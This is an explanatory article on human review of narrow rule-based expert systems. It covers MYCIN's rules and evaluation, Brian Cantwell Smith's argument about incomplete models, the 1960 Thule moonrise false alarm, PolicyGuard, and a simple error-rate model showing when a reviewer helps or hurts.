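# Human Review of Narrow Expert Systems: Advisory Use, Incomplete Models and Responsibility

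## What narrow knowledge-based systems are and how they give advice

An expert system, or knowledge-based system, is a computer program that applies explicitly written specialist knowledge, usually as if-then rules, to problems in one field. Researchers at Stanford University began one of the first, DENDRAL, in the mid-1960s to help chemists work out the structure of organic molecules. Over the next two decades, other groups wrote programs for diagnosing infections, configuring computers and interpreting measurements from oil wells. Many of these programs gave advice, and a physician or an engineer decided what to do with it. Defenders of this arrangement argue that it suits the technology because a program's model of the world always leaves something out, and a person may notice when the omission matters.

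### The parts of an expert system

The standard example is MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford developed in the 1970s to advise physicians on drugs for serious infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the project's 1984 book, divides the program into two main parts. The knowledge base holds facts and rules about infectious disease. The inference engine is the general code that finds the rules relevant to a patient and draws conclusions from them.

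Because the rules are separate from the code that does the reasoning, a specialist can correct a medical rule without touching that code, and a team can even remove all the medical rules and add rules about another subject. Kingston (1987), in *Rule-Based Expert Systems and Beyond*, describes the emptied program, known as a shell, as an expert system without any knowledge. The Stanford group made a shell from MYCIN and used it to build systems in other branches of medicine and in engineering.

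An if-then rule pairs a set of conditions with a conclusion. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives, as a typical example, a rule for identifying a bacterium. If the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is "suggestive evidence (.6)" that it is *Bacteroides*. MYCIN had 200 rules of this kind in 1975 and about 500 by 1978.

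An inference engine can apply its rules in two directions. In forward chaining, it starts from the data and applies every rule whose conditions are met. In backward chaining, it starts from a goal, such as identifying an organism, and collects the rules whose conclusions bear on that goal. Each unresolved condition in those rules then becomes a new goal. MYCIN worked mainly backward. It prompted the physician for laboratory results as it needed them, and for most other facts only when no rule could supply the answer, so every question was part of a line of reasoning.

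### One rule, from patient to prescription

The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a June 1978 session about a 34-year-old man with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. He was a real Stanford patient, though his physicians did not use MYCIN to choose his treatment. The laboratory had found no organisms in the stained smear of his spinal fluid, and the culture was still pending, so the choice of drug had to be based on clinical signs.

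Question 35 was whether the man had caught the infection in hospital. Before answering, the user typed WHY, and the program printed rule 545, which had prompted the question. The rule has six conditions: the infection is meningitis, the smear shows no organisms, the infection is bacterial, the patient has not had neurosurgery, the patient is more than ten days old, and the infection began in hospital. If all six hold, there is evidence for several possible causes, including *E. coli* (.75) and *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.5). The first five conditions already held, and the user answered yes to the sixth.

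The numbers in brackets are certainty factors, which Shortliffe defines in *Details of the Consultation System* as running from −1 to +1. A value of +1 means that a statement is definitely true, −1 means that it is definitely false, and 0 means either that there is no evidence or that the evidence balances. The specialist who contributes a rule sets its factor by judging how strongly the rule's conditions support its conclusion. Shortliffe offered the scheme as an alternative to conditional probability, and the figures are not frequencies of disease.

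The program takes the lowest certainty among the rule's conditions and multiplies it by the rule's factor. A condition at .2 or below counts as false, so the rule does not apply. In this case the weakest condition was that the infection was bacterial, at .98, so the support for *E. coli* was .98 × .75 = .735, printed as .74. When a second rule supports the same conclusion, the program combines the two values X and Y as X + Y(1 − X), which raises the total but never past 1. A second rule, which also drew on the patient's white blood cell count, brought *E. coli* to .93, the figure the formula gives for two contributions of .735.

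Further questions established that the man had serious burns, which strengthened the evidence for *Pseudomonas*, and the program concluded that treatment should cover four organisms. It then chose drugs in a separate stage. In the version that Shortliffe describes, each organism has a list of drugs with the probability that a sample isolated at Stanford Hospital would be sensitive to each one. For *Pseudomonas*, the probability was .96 for gentamicin and .65 for carbenicillin. The program picks the leading drug for each organism and looks for one that will work against several. Other rules then exclude drugs because of allergy, age or the site of the infection. One of these rules excludes cephalothin, which this patient had been receiving for a week, in any case of meningitis.

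After three final questions, on allergies, kidney function and body weight, the system recommended 3.5 grams of ampicillin every four hours together with 119 milligrams of gentamicin every eight hours. It calculated both doses for a 70-kilogram man and included a warning not to mix the two drugs in one bottle. The user could reject a drug and see the next choice.

### Why the builders chose narrow fields

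A domain is narrow when someone can list in advance the objects, properties and relations that matter to its problems. MYCIN came close to that, with a fixed list of 120 organisms and, in 1975, 65 "clinical parameters", meaning properties such as the site of a culture or the age of a patient. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, counts a "closed world", whose vocabulary covers the problem but stays reasonably small, among the marks of a suitable problem. Such a list may still be incomplete. Shortliffe called it "a dubious assumption at present" that MYCIN's parameters included everything clinically relevant.

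By the mid-1980s, researchers had enough experience to give firm advice on which tasks to attempt. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, wrote that the word "expert" should suggest narrow specialization as well as competence, and that a system often succeeds because of its narrow focus. They suggested choosing a task that takes a human expert an hour or two. Simpler technology will probably do for a task that takes a few minutes, and a task that takes much more than a few hours probably requires unbounded knowledge. They also wanted the task to be routine, so that experts would have met it often and could supply test cases. They turned down a request for a system to design device controllers after looking into it briefly and finding that every controller had its own requirements.

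Their strongest warning was about common sense, which they called a "tar pit". They advised against problems that depend on understanding English, complicated spatial models, complex causes or human intentions, since nobody at the time knew how to write such knowledge down. The amount of work required also ruled out a program with general competence. R1, a system that checked and completed computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, covered only one company's product catalogue, but it grew from about 750 rules in 1980 to roughly 3,500 and took more than 50 person-years of work. It went on to configure over 97 percent of the orders for one family of machines.

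### An expert program and a consultant

Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, noted that "expert system" can mean either a program that performs at the level of an expert or a consultant to somebody who has a task to carry out. MYCIN's builders intended both meanings and sometimes called it a consultation system, but its best-known test almost entirely concerned expert performance.

That test, reported in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), compared the program with physicians on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases from hospital records, following rules that ensured a mix of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous disease. Five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment after reading the same written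 summaries that supplied MYCIN's input. MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the patient had actually received brought the total to ten per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. They did not know who had written each prescription, or that one came from a computer.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" or better | Cases acceptable to a majority of raters | Cases where treatment missed a treatable cause |
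|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 55.5% on average (42.5% to 62.5%) | 4.4 of 10 on average | 2 in 50 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 of 10 | 0 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 of 10 | 1 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 of 10 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 of 10 | 3 |

The blinding makes this a good design and removed a weakness of an earlier study, whose raters could have favored one side. The result supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as specialists, but not that it was better than the best of them, whose total was only two ratings lower out of eighty. Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases is a small number, and they had deliberately picked hard ones. The raters often disagreed. In one of the three cases where MYCIN did not get majority approval, four of the eight raters had prescribed penicillin alone, as the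 program did, and the other four wanted to add a second drug.

The study's larger limitation as evidence about advisory use is that no physician in it received MYCIN's advice. The raters judged only the program's own prescriptions, so the results don't show whether a doctor using MYCIN would have prescribed better than the doctor or the program alone. Yu and colleagues left open how the program would affect patient care and whether physicians would accept it, and these questions went unanswered because MYCIN never entered routine clinical use. *Major Lessons from This Work* reports that the team never ran the hospital ward tests it had intended and retired the infectious disease knowledge base in 1978.

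### Four roles for the same kind of rules

How much a program's errors matter depends partly on how its output is used. Some systems only provide information. MEDIPHOR, an earlier Stanford project, warned physicians of possible drug interactions and left the treatment to them. MYCIN was first planned as a similar monitoring system that would flag inappropriate antibiotic prescriptions. Its designers soon saw that recognizing a bad choice of antibiotic would require expert knowledge, and that a program with this knowledge could, with small changes, offer consultations.

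MYCIN thus came to recommend drugs and doses, which a physician would have had to prescribe. Advisory use, strictly defined, means that the system recommends and a person with authority decides. A critiquing system is a variant that comments on an answer the person has already proposed.

Other systems act unless a person objects. Norway's tax authority sends most taxpayers a completed return, which stands if they do nothing by the deadline. Some systems act alone. In many hospital laboratories, software releases a routine blood result to the ward without a technician looking at it first, provided the value passes a set of written checks.

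A human is in the loop when the system's output cannot take effect without that person's decision. By this definition, a physician reading a MEDIPHOR warning or a MYCIN recommendation is in the loop. The Norwegian taxpayer can correct the return but is not in the loop, because the assessment is the same whether the taxpayer checks the return and agrees with it or never opens it. A person can be in the loop without reviewing the output carefully.

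### Where rule-based systems still run

Few vendors now advertise an "expert system", but programs of this kind remain in daily use. Electronic prescribing software compares a new order with the patient's allergies and other medicines and displays an alert when a rule matches. Benefit agencies encode entitlement conditions, such as age, income and household size, and compute awards from them. Tax software asks the user questions in an order that depends on earlier answers, much as MYCIN did. These programs descend fairly directly from earlier expert systems. The commercial products that Kingston listed in 1987 included a program that advised British employers on the rules for statutory sick pay.

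Law and administration suit the method because their rules are already written down. When a legislature changes a tax threshold, a programmer can change the corresponding value and know which cases the change will affect.

Other systems learn from data. Their developers supply examples, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the outputs fit. Chatbots and programs that read medical scans are built this way, and they can handle free text and images that no one could have reduced to a list of conditions. But there is usually no single written rule behind an answer that a reviewer could read and dispute, as there was in MYCIN. One rule in MYCIN's sample consultation uses the patient's race as a condition. On request, the program printed the rule with its author's name, a one-sentence medical justification and a reference to a 1976 journal article, which is enough for a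 skeptical physician to start checking. Clancey (2019), who had worked on MYCIN's explanations, recalled that the expert system projects of the 1970s treated such explanations as an obvious design requirement, and argued that neural networks had not made explicit models obsolete. Many current products combine the two methods, for instance by using a learned model to read a document and fixed rules to decide what follows from it.

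## Why the model inside such a system is always incomplete

MYCIN could reason about infections because its builders had fixed a list of organisms and patient properties, but that list also limited what it could take into account. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox and Stanford, argued that every computer program has a limit of this kind. In *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985), written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, he asked whether a proof that the programs in missile warning and launch systems were correct should reassure people, and he answered no. His reasons apply equally to a program that prescribes antibiotics.

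### From representation to action

A computer works on representations, which are explicit descriptions of the facts relevant to its task. In an expert system, these are the rules and the data about the current case.

Representations in turn presuppose a model, by which Smith means a particular, limited way of conceiving the world. Before anyone can write a program that administers a drug, someone has to decide how to describe a patient, perhaps by weight, age and sex, and how to model the body's absorption of the drug. They might assume that the rate is proportional to the patient's weight or body surface area, or that it depends on several properties at once. The program's rules can then refer only to things in the model.

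Every model leaves things out. The drug model omits the patient's taste in music, and it should, because a model that included everything would be as complicated as the world and nobody could reason with it. Incompleteness is therefore not a sign of careless work. A more careful designer would leave out fewer important things but still leave out a great deal.

Any action based on the model, however, takes place in the real world, where things the model leaves out can change the result. If a patient has a trait that alters a drug's effect, the drug will affect him differently even if no rule mentions that trait. Smith gives examples from traffic lights. Many lights change when a detector under the road senses metal, and cyclists often wait in vain because a bicycle contains too little iron. Smith also once saw the cross-traffic get a green light when a tractor was only halfway across the intersection,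 because the system was timed for faster vehicles.

These steps show that every model omits something, not that every program will do harm. Most omissions make no difference to the decision, which Smith recognizes when he says that the model behind a famous false alarm failed to match the world "in a crucial and relevant way". But nobody can certify that the remaining omissions are harmless, because the program cannot assess a fact it has no means of representing, and the designers can assess only the omissions they have thought of. A consequential omission is therefore always possible, and it becomes more likely to matter as the system handles more cases and more varied ones.

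### What a proof of correctness covers

Program verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that programs are correct. A specification describes the result a program should produce, and the program gives the steps for producing it. In Smith's illustration, the specification for a milk-delivery system might require one delivery to each store by the shortest total route, while the program would give the driver's steps, such as going four blocks north, turning right and stopping at the grocery on the corner. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification.

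Smith uses a program for factoring numbers to show how little a proof that a program meets its specification can guarantee. The specification requires the program to take a number C and produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and tests it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14, and it will always return 1 and the original number. The proof is sound, since 1 × 14 = 14, but the programmer forgot to specify that the factors should be other than 1 and the number itself. Requiring that neither A nor B equal 1 would still permit −1 and −14.

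A proof of correctness shows that a program agrees with its specification. Both are formal descriptions written in terms of the same model, so the proof does not show whether that model fits the world. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to drop the word "correctness" and call the result "relative consistency". A simulation has the same limitation, because the simulated world is also built from the model.

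Writing a better specification helps, but Smith doubts that anyone can completely specify even an ordinary object. A buyer might specify a refrigerator that stays between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, uses at most 200 watts and holds half a cubic meter. That list doesn't rule out a cold plastic bag, or a machine that flings projectiles when the door opens. People who write contracts leave such exclusions unstated and rely on readers' common sense.

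The same point holds for a knowledge base. Its builders can check that no two rules contradict each other and that every rule can apply to some possible case, and they can run the system on old cases. Medical rules could pass all these checks and still contain nothing about a side effect that nobody had reported when the specialists wrote them. Checking is still worthwhile. Smith says that trying to construct a proof often reveals errors because it forces programmers to state their model fully.

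The most detailed reply to Smith came from Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who studies aircraft accidents. In *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) objected to Smith's claim that abstraction does "violence" to its subject. Calling a jacket red leaves out its size and its pockets, but the statement is still exactly true. Ladkin also argued that designers cannot be confined to their models, because they need some access to the world apart from a model to judge whether it resembles the world. They could then describe the relevant features of the world directly in the specification.

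Ladkin is right that an incomplete description need not be false, but the case for human review does not require it to be. Every rule in a medical knowledge base could be true and the recommendation could still be wrong, because no rule mentions some relevant fact about the patient. Similarly, his argument about access to the world shows that designers can describe a feature accurately once they have seen that it matters, but not that they will notice every feature that matters. The two men largely agree on the practical point. Ladkin calls requirements, the statement of what a system is supposed to do, the logical weak point, and he accepts that nobody can establish precisely whether a drug dispenser or a missile warning system does what its users intend.

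### The moonrise at Thule

On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning radar station at Thule, Greenland, detected the moon rising over Norway and reported it as a massive Soviet missile attack on the United States. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the signals reached NORAD, the command center, with a stated certainty of 99.9 percent. NORAD went to its highest level of alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. Accounts disagree about how many missiles the system reported, and Smith's version relies on newspaper stories from December 1960 by way of a 1972 book, but the cause of the alarm is not in dispute.

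According to Smith, the equipment worked and the program behaved correctly given its model, but the designers had not foreseen that the moon would reflect the radar's signals. They knew about the moon but had not thought to include it in a model of missile attacks. A formal proof would not have revealed the problem, because the specification would have left out the moon too.

The officers who assessed the threat did not launch a counterattack. Smith gives three reasons to doubt the warning: international tensions were not especially high, the system was newly installed, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. None of these is a fact about radar echoes, so they could not have figured in the system's assessment. The officers only needed to see that a real attack was very unlikely, and they could do that without working out what had caused the signals.

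Two later false alarms show that incomplete models are only one source of error. In November 1979, an operator loaded a training tape simulating a Soviet attack onto a computer that then happened to go into service, and NORAD took the data for a real attack for about six minutes. In another incident, a faulty chip put random digits into the count of incoming missiles. Better operating procedures and hardware can deal with mistakes like these, but at Thule the designers would first have had to realize that their model was missing something.

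Thule is a vivid illustration but limited evidence. The warning system was not an expert system of MYCIN's kind, and a single success does not show how often people reject false warnings. The officers also had time to confer. Smith was worried about proposed systems that would make launch decisions within seconds, and he thought people should be just as uneasy about a person deciding that quickly.

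### The 1985 panel and the problem of brittleness

Smith discussed the subject again that year on a panel at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, *Expert Systems: How Far Can They Go?* (1985). The other speakers were Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist known for his early work on language understanding; Randall Davis of MIT, who had worked on MYCIN; and Stuart Dreyfus, a Berkeley engineer who studied how people acquire skills.

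A rule-based system can fail even when each of its rules is sound. A rule links a few conditions to a conclusion that usually follows from them, and sooner or later a case will meet those conditions but differ in some other way that matters.

Winograd was concerned about the blindness that designers create when they choose a program's categories in advance. In Smith's cyclist example, the traffic system registers metal, so it does not detect a waiting bicycle at all and cannot flag it as a difficult case, log an error or request help. *Blindness in Designing* (1988), a technical report on intelligent systems, also used the word "blindness" to describe expert systems. It warned of "undue faith" in programs promoted for air traffic control, power plants and weapons, although nobody could know how they would behave in untested situations.

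Dreyfus argued that a system built from rules could reach competence but not expertise. He and his brother Hubert, a philosopher, had described five stages of skill, from novice to expert. Beginners follow explicit rules, while experts mostly recognize what a situation calls for because they have met many like it. Experts often cannot turn this ability into rules that a programmer could write down.

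MYCIN's best-known test compared how well physicians and the program reasoned from written summaries of patients. Outside specialists rated the program's prescriptions at least as highly as those of Stanford's own faculty, which seems to count against Dreyfus. But somebody had already decided which facts about each patient to record in the summaries, so the test did not measure an expert's ability to notice, at the bedside, something the summary lacks.

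An incomplete model makes a system brittle, meaning that the quality of its answers falls sharply on cases its designers did not foresee. A physician will often recognize that a disease is unfamiliar and call a colleague, but a rule-based program applies whichever rules match and prints its conclusion in the usual format. In John McCarthy's example, MYCIN recommended only an antibiotic for a cholera patient. The model is always incomplete, but brittleness appears only when a case depends on something missing from it, so a system can run well for months before anyone discovers a serious gap.

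### Adding more rules

If a system fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge, the obvious remedy is to add it. *Expert Systems and Mathematical Logic* (McCarthy, 1989) surveys the areas of common-sense knowledge and discusses mathematical logic as a language for it. Douglas Lenat, who took part in a meeting of expert-system pioneers recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2019), led a project to give computers common sense by writing it down explicitly. This approach aims to supply the general background knowledge that narrow systems lack.

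More knowledge does make failures rarer. A warning system with a rule about the moon would not have raised the alarm at Thule. But every added rule is another representation, and it depends on a model just as the existing rules do. Likewise, in the factoring example, ruling out 1 and 14 helped but left −1 and −14. A larger knowledge base has fewer consequential gaps, but it provides no way to confirm that none remain.

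Smith observed in 1985 that computer programs had no common sense. Large language models have since acquired a good deal of it, but a rule-based system benefits only to the extent that its designers let such a model influence the decision. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a system that deliberately keeps this influence small. PolicyGuard checks non-disclosure agreements, contracts that protect confidential information, against a company's written policies. A language model answers narrow true-or-false questions about the text, such as whether the agreement covers information disclosed orally. A separate program then applies fixed logical rules to the answers to decide whether to flag a problem.

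The division of labor has clear advantages. Malik and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on 95 policies and five real contracts, which gave 475 decisions that the company's legal team had verified. PolicyGuard was right 93.4 percent of the time on average. GPT-4.1, the language model PolicyGuard uses, was right 75.8 percent of the time when asked directly whether each contract complied. PolicyGuard also gave the same answer in all ten runs for 97 percent of the decisions. That consistency is useful to a legal department, but the system will apply a fixed rule just as consistently to a contract the rule does not suit.

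Legal experts found several kinds of problems while building and checking the system. One question asked whether someone had to mark information as confidential "at the time of disclosure". This added a timing condition that the policy was not meant to include, so they reworded the question. In another case, the language model answered every question correctly, but the rule that combined the answers flagged too much, so they simplified the rule. Both mistakes were in the written model, and correcting it was the right response.

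In a third case, a rule fired correctly on the facts, but the legal reviewers read the whole contract and decided that the flagged clause did not require action there. They left the rule unchanged and recorded an exception for that contract, because narrowing the rule might have caused the system to miss real problems in later ones.

This decision shows that adding a rule can introduce errors. An exception written into the knowledge base applies to every future case that meets its conditions, including cases in which it would be wrong, whereas a reviewer's exception applies only to the contract under review. The reviewers could also draw on more than the program did, since PolicyGuard applies each rule to the passages it retrieves and does not connect the parties, duties and exceptions across the whole document. A later version might do so and handle this contract correctly. However, this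 is a single anecdote, and Malik and colleagues do not report how often such exceptions arose. Because they keep the clause and the reasons for the decision confidential, outsiders cannot judge whether the reviewers were right.

### Formal theories of decision

Another reply to Smith's argument is that expert systems fail because their builders copy the habits of human experts, and that a sound mathematical theory would make the systems safer. Fox (1990) argues this carefully in *Safe expert systems*, whose title presents a choice between simulating experts and constructing formal theories. The paper appeared when critics were calling for restrictions on unsupervised systems in safety-critical work. Fox, a researcher on medical decision support, cited decades of psychological studies showing that people judge probabilities poorly, hold inconsistent preferences and forget relevant facts. A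 program that reproduces what experts say may reproduce these faults.

Classical decision theory offers a stricter method. For each possible action, the program multiplies the probability of each state the world might be in by the value of the action's outcome in that state, then adds the results. The total for an action a is its expected value, the sum of P(s) × U(a, s) over all states s. The program chooses the action with the highest expected value. If the probabilities and values are right, no other choice does better on average.

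But somebody has to list the states. A simplified warning system, with invented figures, shows what follows when the list is incomplete. Suppose that the chance of an attack at a given moment is one in a million, and that an attack would produce a certain pattern of echoes 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that the designers have listed all the harmless causes they can think of and estimate that together these produce the pattern once in a billion moments. When the pattern appears, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability of an attack as

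0.0000009 ÷ (0.0000009 + 0.000000001) ≈ 0.999.

The system reports an attack with 99.9 percent certainty, and its arithmetic is correct. But if the moon is rising within the radar's view 1 percent of the time, and produces the same pattern on 90 percent of those occasions, including it adds 0.009 to the denominator and the probability of an attack falls to about one in ten thousand. Leaving the moon off the list of causes in effect gives it a probability of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise under Bayes' rule. Even a high stated certainty therefore accounts only for the causes that the designers included.

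Fox wrote that classical procedures are inflexible when something unanticipated happens and may therefore need critical monitoring and supervision. A better system would recognize that a decision is needed, work out what kind of decision it is, formulate the options and revise any of these as new information comes in. Classical theory, he said, gives little guidance on how to build these abilities. He also wanted people to be able to find out why an error occurred and, where practical, a skilled supervisor to be able to override the system. Even a clever combination of logic and probability was in his view "not by itself an adequate basis for fully autonomous decision making". His proposal would make a model's reasoning more reliable and the model easier to inspect, while keeping a person in charge of cases the model does not fit.

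### Narrow and systematic domains

Smith's argument is weakest for the most regular fields. He borrows Winograd's term "systematic domains" for areas in which people have already clearly defined the relevant objects, properties and relations. His examples are bacteremia (bacteria in the blood), warehouse inventories and the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport. He contrasts them with negotiation and teaching, where the outcome depends on what people intend. This distinction matches the advice that builders of expert systems gave one another to choose narrow, routine tasks.

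Some tasks are so regular that there is no gap between model and world. A program that finds the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers deals only with arithmetic, and Ladkin argues that a proof can show that it does exactly what its users want. The computer may still break down, but a specification can allow for this by requiring that either the answer is right or the hardware has failed. Smith more or less concedes the point, calling the relation between model and world "relatively unproblematic" in mathematics.

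Payroll and tax programs come close to having a complete model. Bobrow and colleagues observed that even an ordinary payroll program contains knowledge of accounting and taxes, and that a knowledge-based version could also answer hypothetical questions, such as how two more deductions would change an employee's tax. Once taxable income is given, the tax due depends only on the legislature's formula, so a program that applies the formula accurately gives the right answer.

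The gap reappears when an official has to describe a real person in the formula's terms, such as by deciding whether a payment was a wage or a gift, or whether two people who share a house form one household. The statute names these categories but does not list every arrangement people make. Most cases are clear, and a program can handle them in bulk. In an unusual case, the program can calculate correctly and still produce the wrong award because the entry "household of two" did not fit the people it described.

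Smith's other examples are only relatively systematic. Blood infections are a well-ordered subject, but a patient with one may also have an injury, a second illness or a reason to refuse treatment, and Shortliffe himself doubted that MYCIN's parameters covered everything clinically relevant. The flight paths of arriving aircraft are also highly regular, yet the systems that land planes combine computers with people. Smith attributes this to unforeseeable events, some of which result from human action. A narrow field makes consequential omissions rarer, often rare enough for a system to be very useful, but it eliminates them only where the rules determine the right answer and the inputs need no interpretation.

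### People also reason from partial models

Smith grants that human thinking is as partial as computation. A physician does not consider everything about a patient either, and no person has a complete model to check the machine's against. If incompleteness alone disqualified a decision-maker, it would disqualify people too.

Smith thinks the difference lies in what people expect of each other. Nobody demands that a person be provably correct. A soldier's orders are bound to be incomplete, so his superiors rely on his judgment when the orders do not fit the situation, and an army may court-martial him if he commits an atrocity by following them. He says we ask people to be reliable and responsible, and that these qualities come partly from experience, because people who act in the world find out where their ideas about it were wrong. Fox cites similar findings by the psychologist James Shanteau,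 who observed that experts know when to make exceptions to general rules and which decisions they should not make at all.

A human reviewer therefore needs a different model from the program's, not necessarily a better one, so that each may include something the other omits. At Thule, the program could analyze radar signals that no officer could have interpreted unaided, while the officers knew where Khrushchev was. A reviewer with the same training and assumptions as the specialists who wrote the rules is likely to omit the same things, so the review will add less.

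People can also make matters worse. The designers of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant provided for considerable human intervention, but the operators failed to act appropriately in the 1979 accident. Smith uses the case to show that designers face a dilemma, since keeping people out makes a system's behavior easier to predict, but letting them in makes it possible to correct the system's mistakes. A program's suggestions may also sway a reviewer's judgment. In an experiment on flight planning, a poor computer suggestion led some users to choose worse routes.

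A reviewing physician who examines the patient may learn something that no rule mentions. If the physician sees only the program's data and recommendation, he or she can apply general medical knowledge to them, but cannot notice a fact about the patient that the form had no place for.

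## How review by a person lowers the risk, and when it does not

Because their models were incomplete, researchers on expert systems suggested that designers build "cooperative" systems that work with a person instead of "automated" ones. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for en-route flight planning*, which describes an experiment with 30 airline pilots, reports this suggestion. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, call the person in the loop the typical "safety valve" for a brittle system.

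### The argument in five premises

The argument for advisory use depends on five claims, any of which may be false in a particular workplace:

1. The system will sometimes give wrong advice.
2. The reviewer knows relevant things that the system's model omits.
3. The reviewer notices when this knowledge conflicts with the advice.
4. The reviewer has the time and authority to act on the conflict.
5. The reviewer seldom replaces right advice with wrong.

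If a system never gives wrong advice, a reviewer has nothing to correct and can only introduce errors. A payroll program that applies a tax formula to undisputed figures is close to such a system. It is safe to assume that most other systems sometimes give wrong advice. Smith and colleagues trace brittleness to four causes: designers cannot anticipate every scenario, they fail to foresee how the system will behave, they implement the design wrongly, or they deliberately use a model they know is oversimplified because of cost, time or technical limits.

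If the second premise is false, the reviewer may still catch a mistyped body weight but not an omission in the model. A reviewer who has the relevant knowledge must also think of it at the right moment. A doctor may know that a patient lives far from any laboratory and still approve a drug that requires weekly blood tests, and the program may give no hint of the problem. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the European Union's own institutions, warns against assuming that a system will hand unusual cases over to a person.

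Poland's employment offices show how the fourth premise can fail. Between 2014 and 2019 they used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person received. Advisors were formally allowed to override a category, but the EDPS reports that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. An advisor could therefore see that a category was wrong and still leave it unchanged.

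If the fifth premise is false, review replaces one set of errors with another. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), mentions this risk in *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI systems. It asks organizations to have a way to reverse the decisions of a "rogue" reviewer.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, draw a similar list from philosophy, law and psychology. In their account, a person overseeing a system can reliably reduce risk only with the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and "fitting intentions", meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk. Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive, which a very dull job can take away. The condition on intentions adds to the five premises, because a reviewer with knowledge, time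 and authority may still let an error pass if correcting it would be inconvenient.

Reviewers sometimes notice errors and act on them. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied workers who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline with the help of an algorithm's risk score. The workers were less likely to follow the score when it misestimated the risk, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. This is good evidence that the second, third and fourth premises held in that office. Whether the workers made fewer mistakes overall also depends on how often they rejected correct scores.

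### The error rate with review

Whether review lowers the error rate depends on three numbers. The first, p, is the chance that the advice is wrong. The second, d, is the catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer replaces with right ones. The third, f, is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones.

A reviewed decision can be wrong because the advice was wrong and the reviewer did not correct it, which has probability p(1 − d), or because the advice was right and the reviewer spoiled it, which has probability (1 − p)f. Therefore

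error rate with review = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f.

Suppose a system is wrong in a fraction p of cases, and a reviewer corrects a fraction d of its errors but changes a fraction f of its correct answers to wrong ones. Review then removes errors at the rate p·d and adds them at the rate (1 − p)·f, so it lowers the error rate only if p·d is greater than (1 − p)·f.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer catches 60 percent of wrong recommendations (d = 0.6) and spoils 1 percent of right ones (f = 0.01). The table shows how 10,000 cases turn out with two programs of different quality.

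| | Advice wrong in 5% of cases | Advice wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 300 | 60 |
| Wrong recommendations left uncorrected | 200 | 40 |
| Right recommendations spoiled | 95 | 99 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 295 (2.95%) | 139 (1.39%) |

The same reviewer reduces the first program's errors by about two-fifths but increases the second's by about the same proportion. This is because the second program is more accurate, so it makes fewer errors for the reviewer to catch and gives slightly more correct answers that the reviewer could wrongly change.

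At the break-even point the gains and losses are equal: p·d = (1 − p)·f. Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives p(d + f) = f, so

p = f / (d + f).

With the illustrative figures, this is 0.01 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.6 percent. Review by this person lowers a program's error rate if the program is wrong more often than that, and raises it if the program is wrong less often.

The break-even point is sensitive to f. A reviewer who caught every wrong recommendation but spoiled 1 percent of right ones would have a break-even point of just under 1 percent, while one who caught only 60 percent of wrong recommendations but spoiled 0.2 percent of right ones would have a break-even point of about 0.33 percent. An organization with an accurate program may therefore gain more by discouraging unnecessary changes than by helping reviewers catch more errors.

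Review removes the most errors when the advice is bad, but it may still leave far too many. If a program is wrong 30 percent of the time, the reviewer in the example lowers the error rate to 12.7 percent, which few hospitals or benefit offices would accept. The EDPS advises in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) that an organization should not put a system into production if it needs frequent intervention to work properly.

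The second, third and fourth premises all contribute to d. To use invented figures, if the reviewer has the missing knowledge in 80 percent of the cases where the advice is wrong, notices the conflict in 85 percent of those, and makes the right correction in 90 percent of the cases where they notice it, the catch rate is 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.9, or about 61 percent. Nearly four errors in ten get through, even though each rate is fairly high on its own.

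*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The catch rate measures something slightly stricter than the absence of over-reliance, because a reviewer who replaces the program's wrong dose with another wrong dose has avoided over-reliance but has not caught the error.

### Measured values from a difficult task

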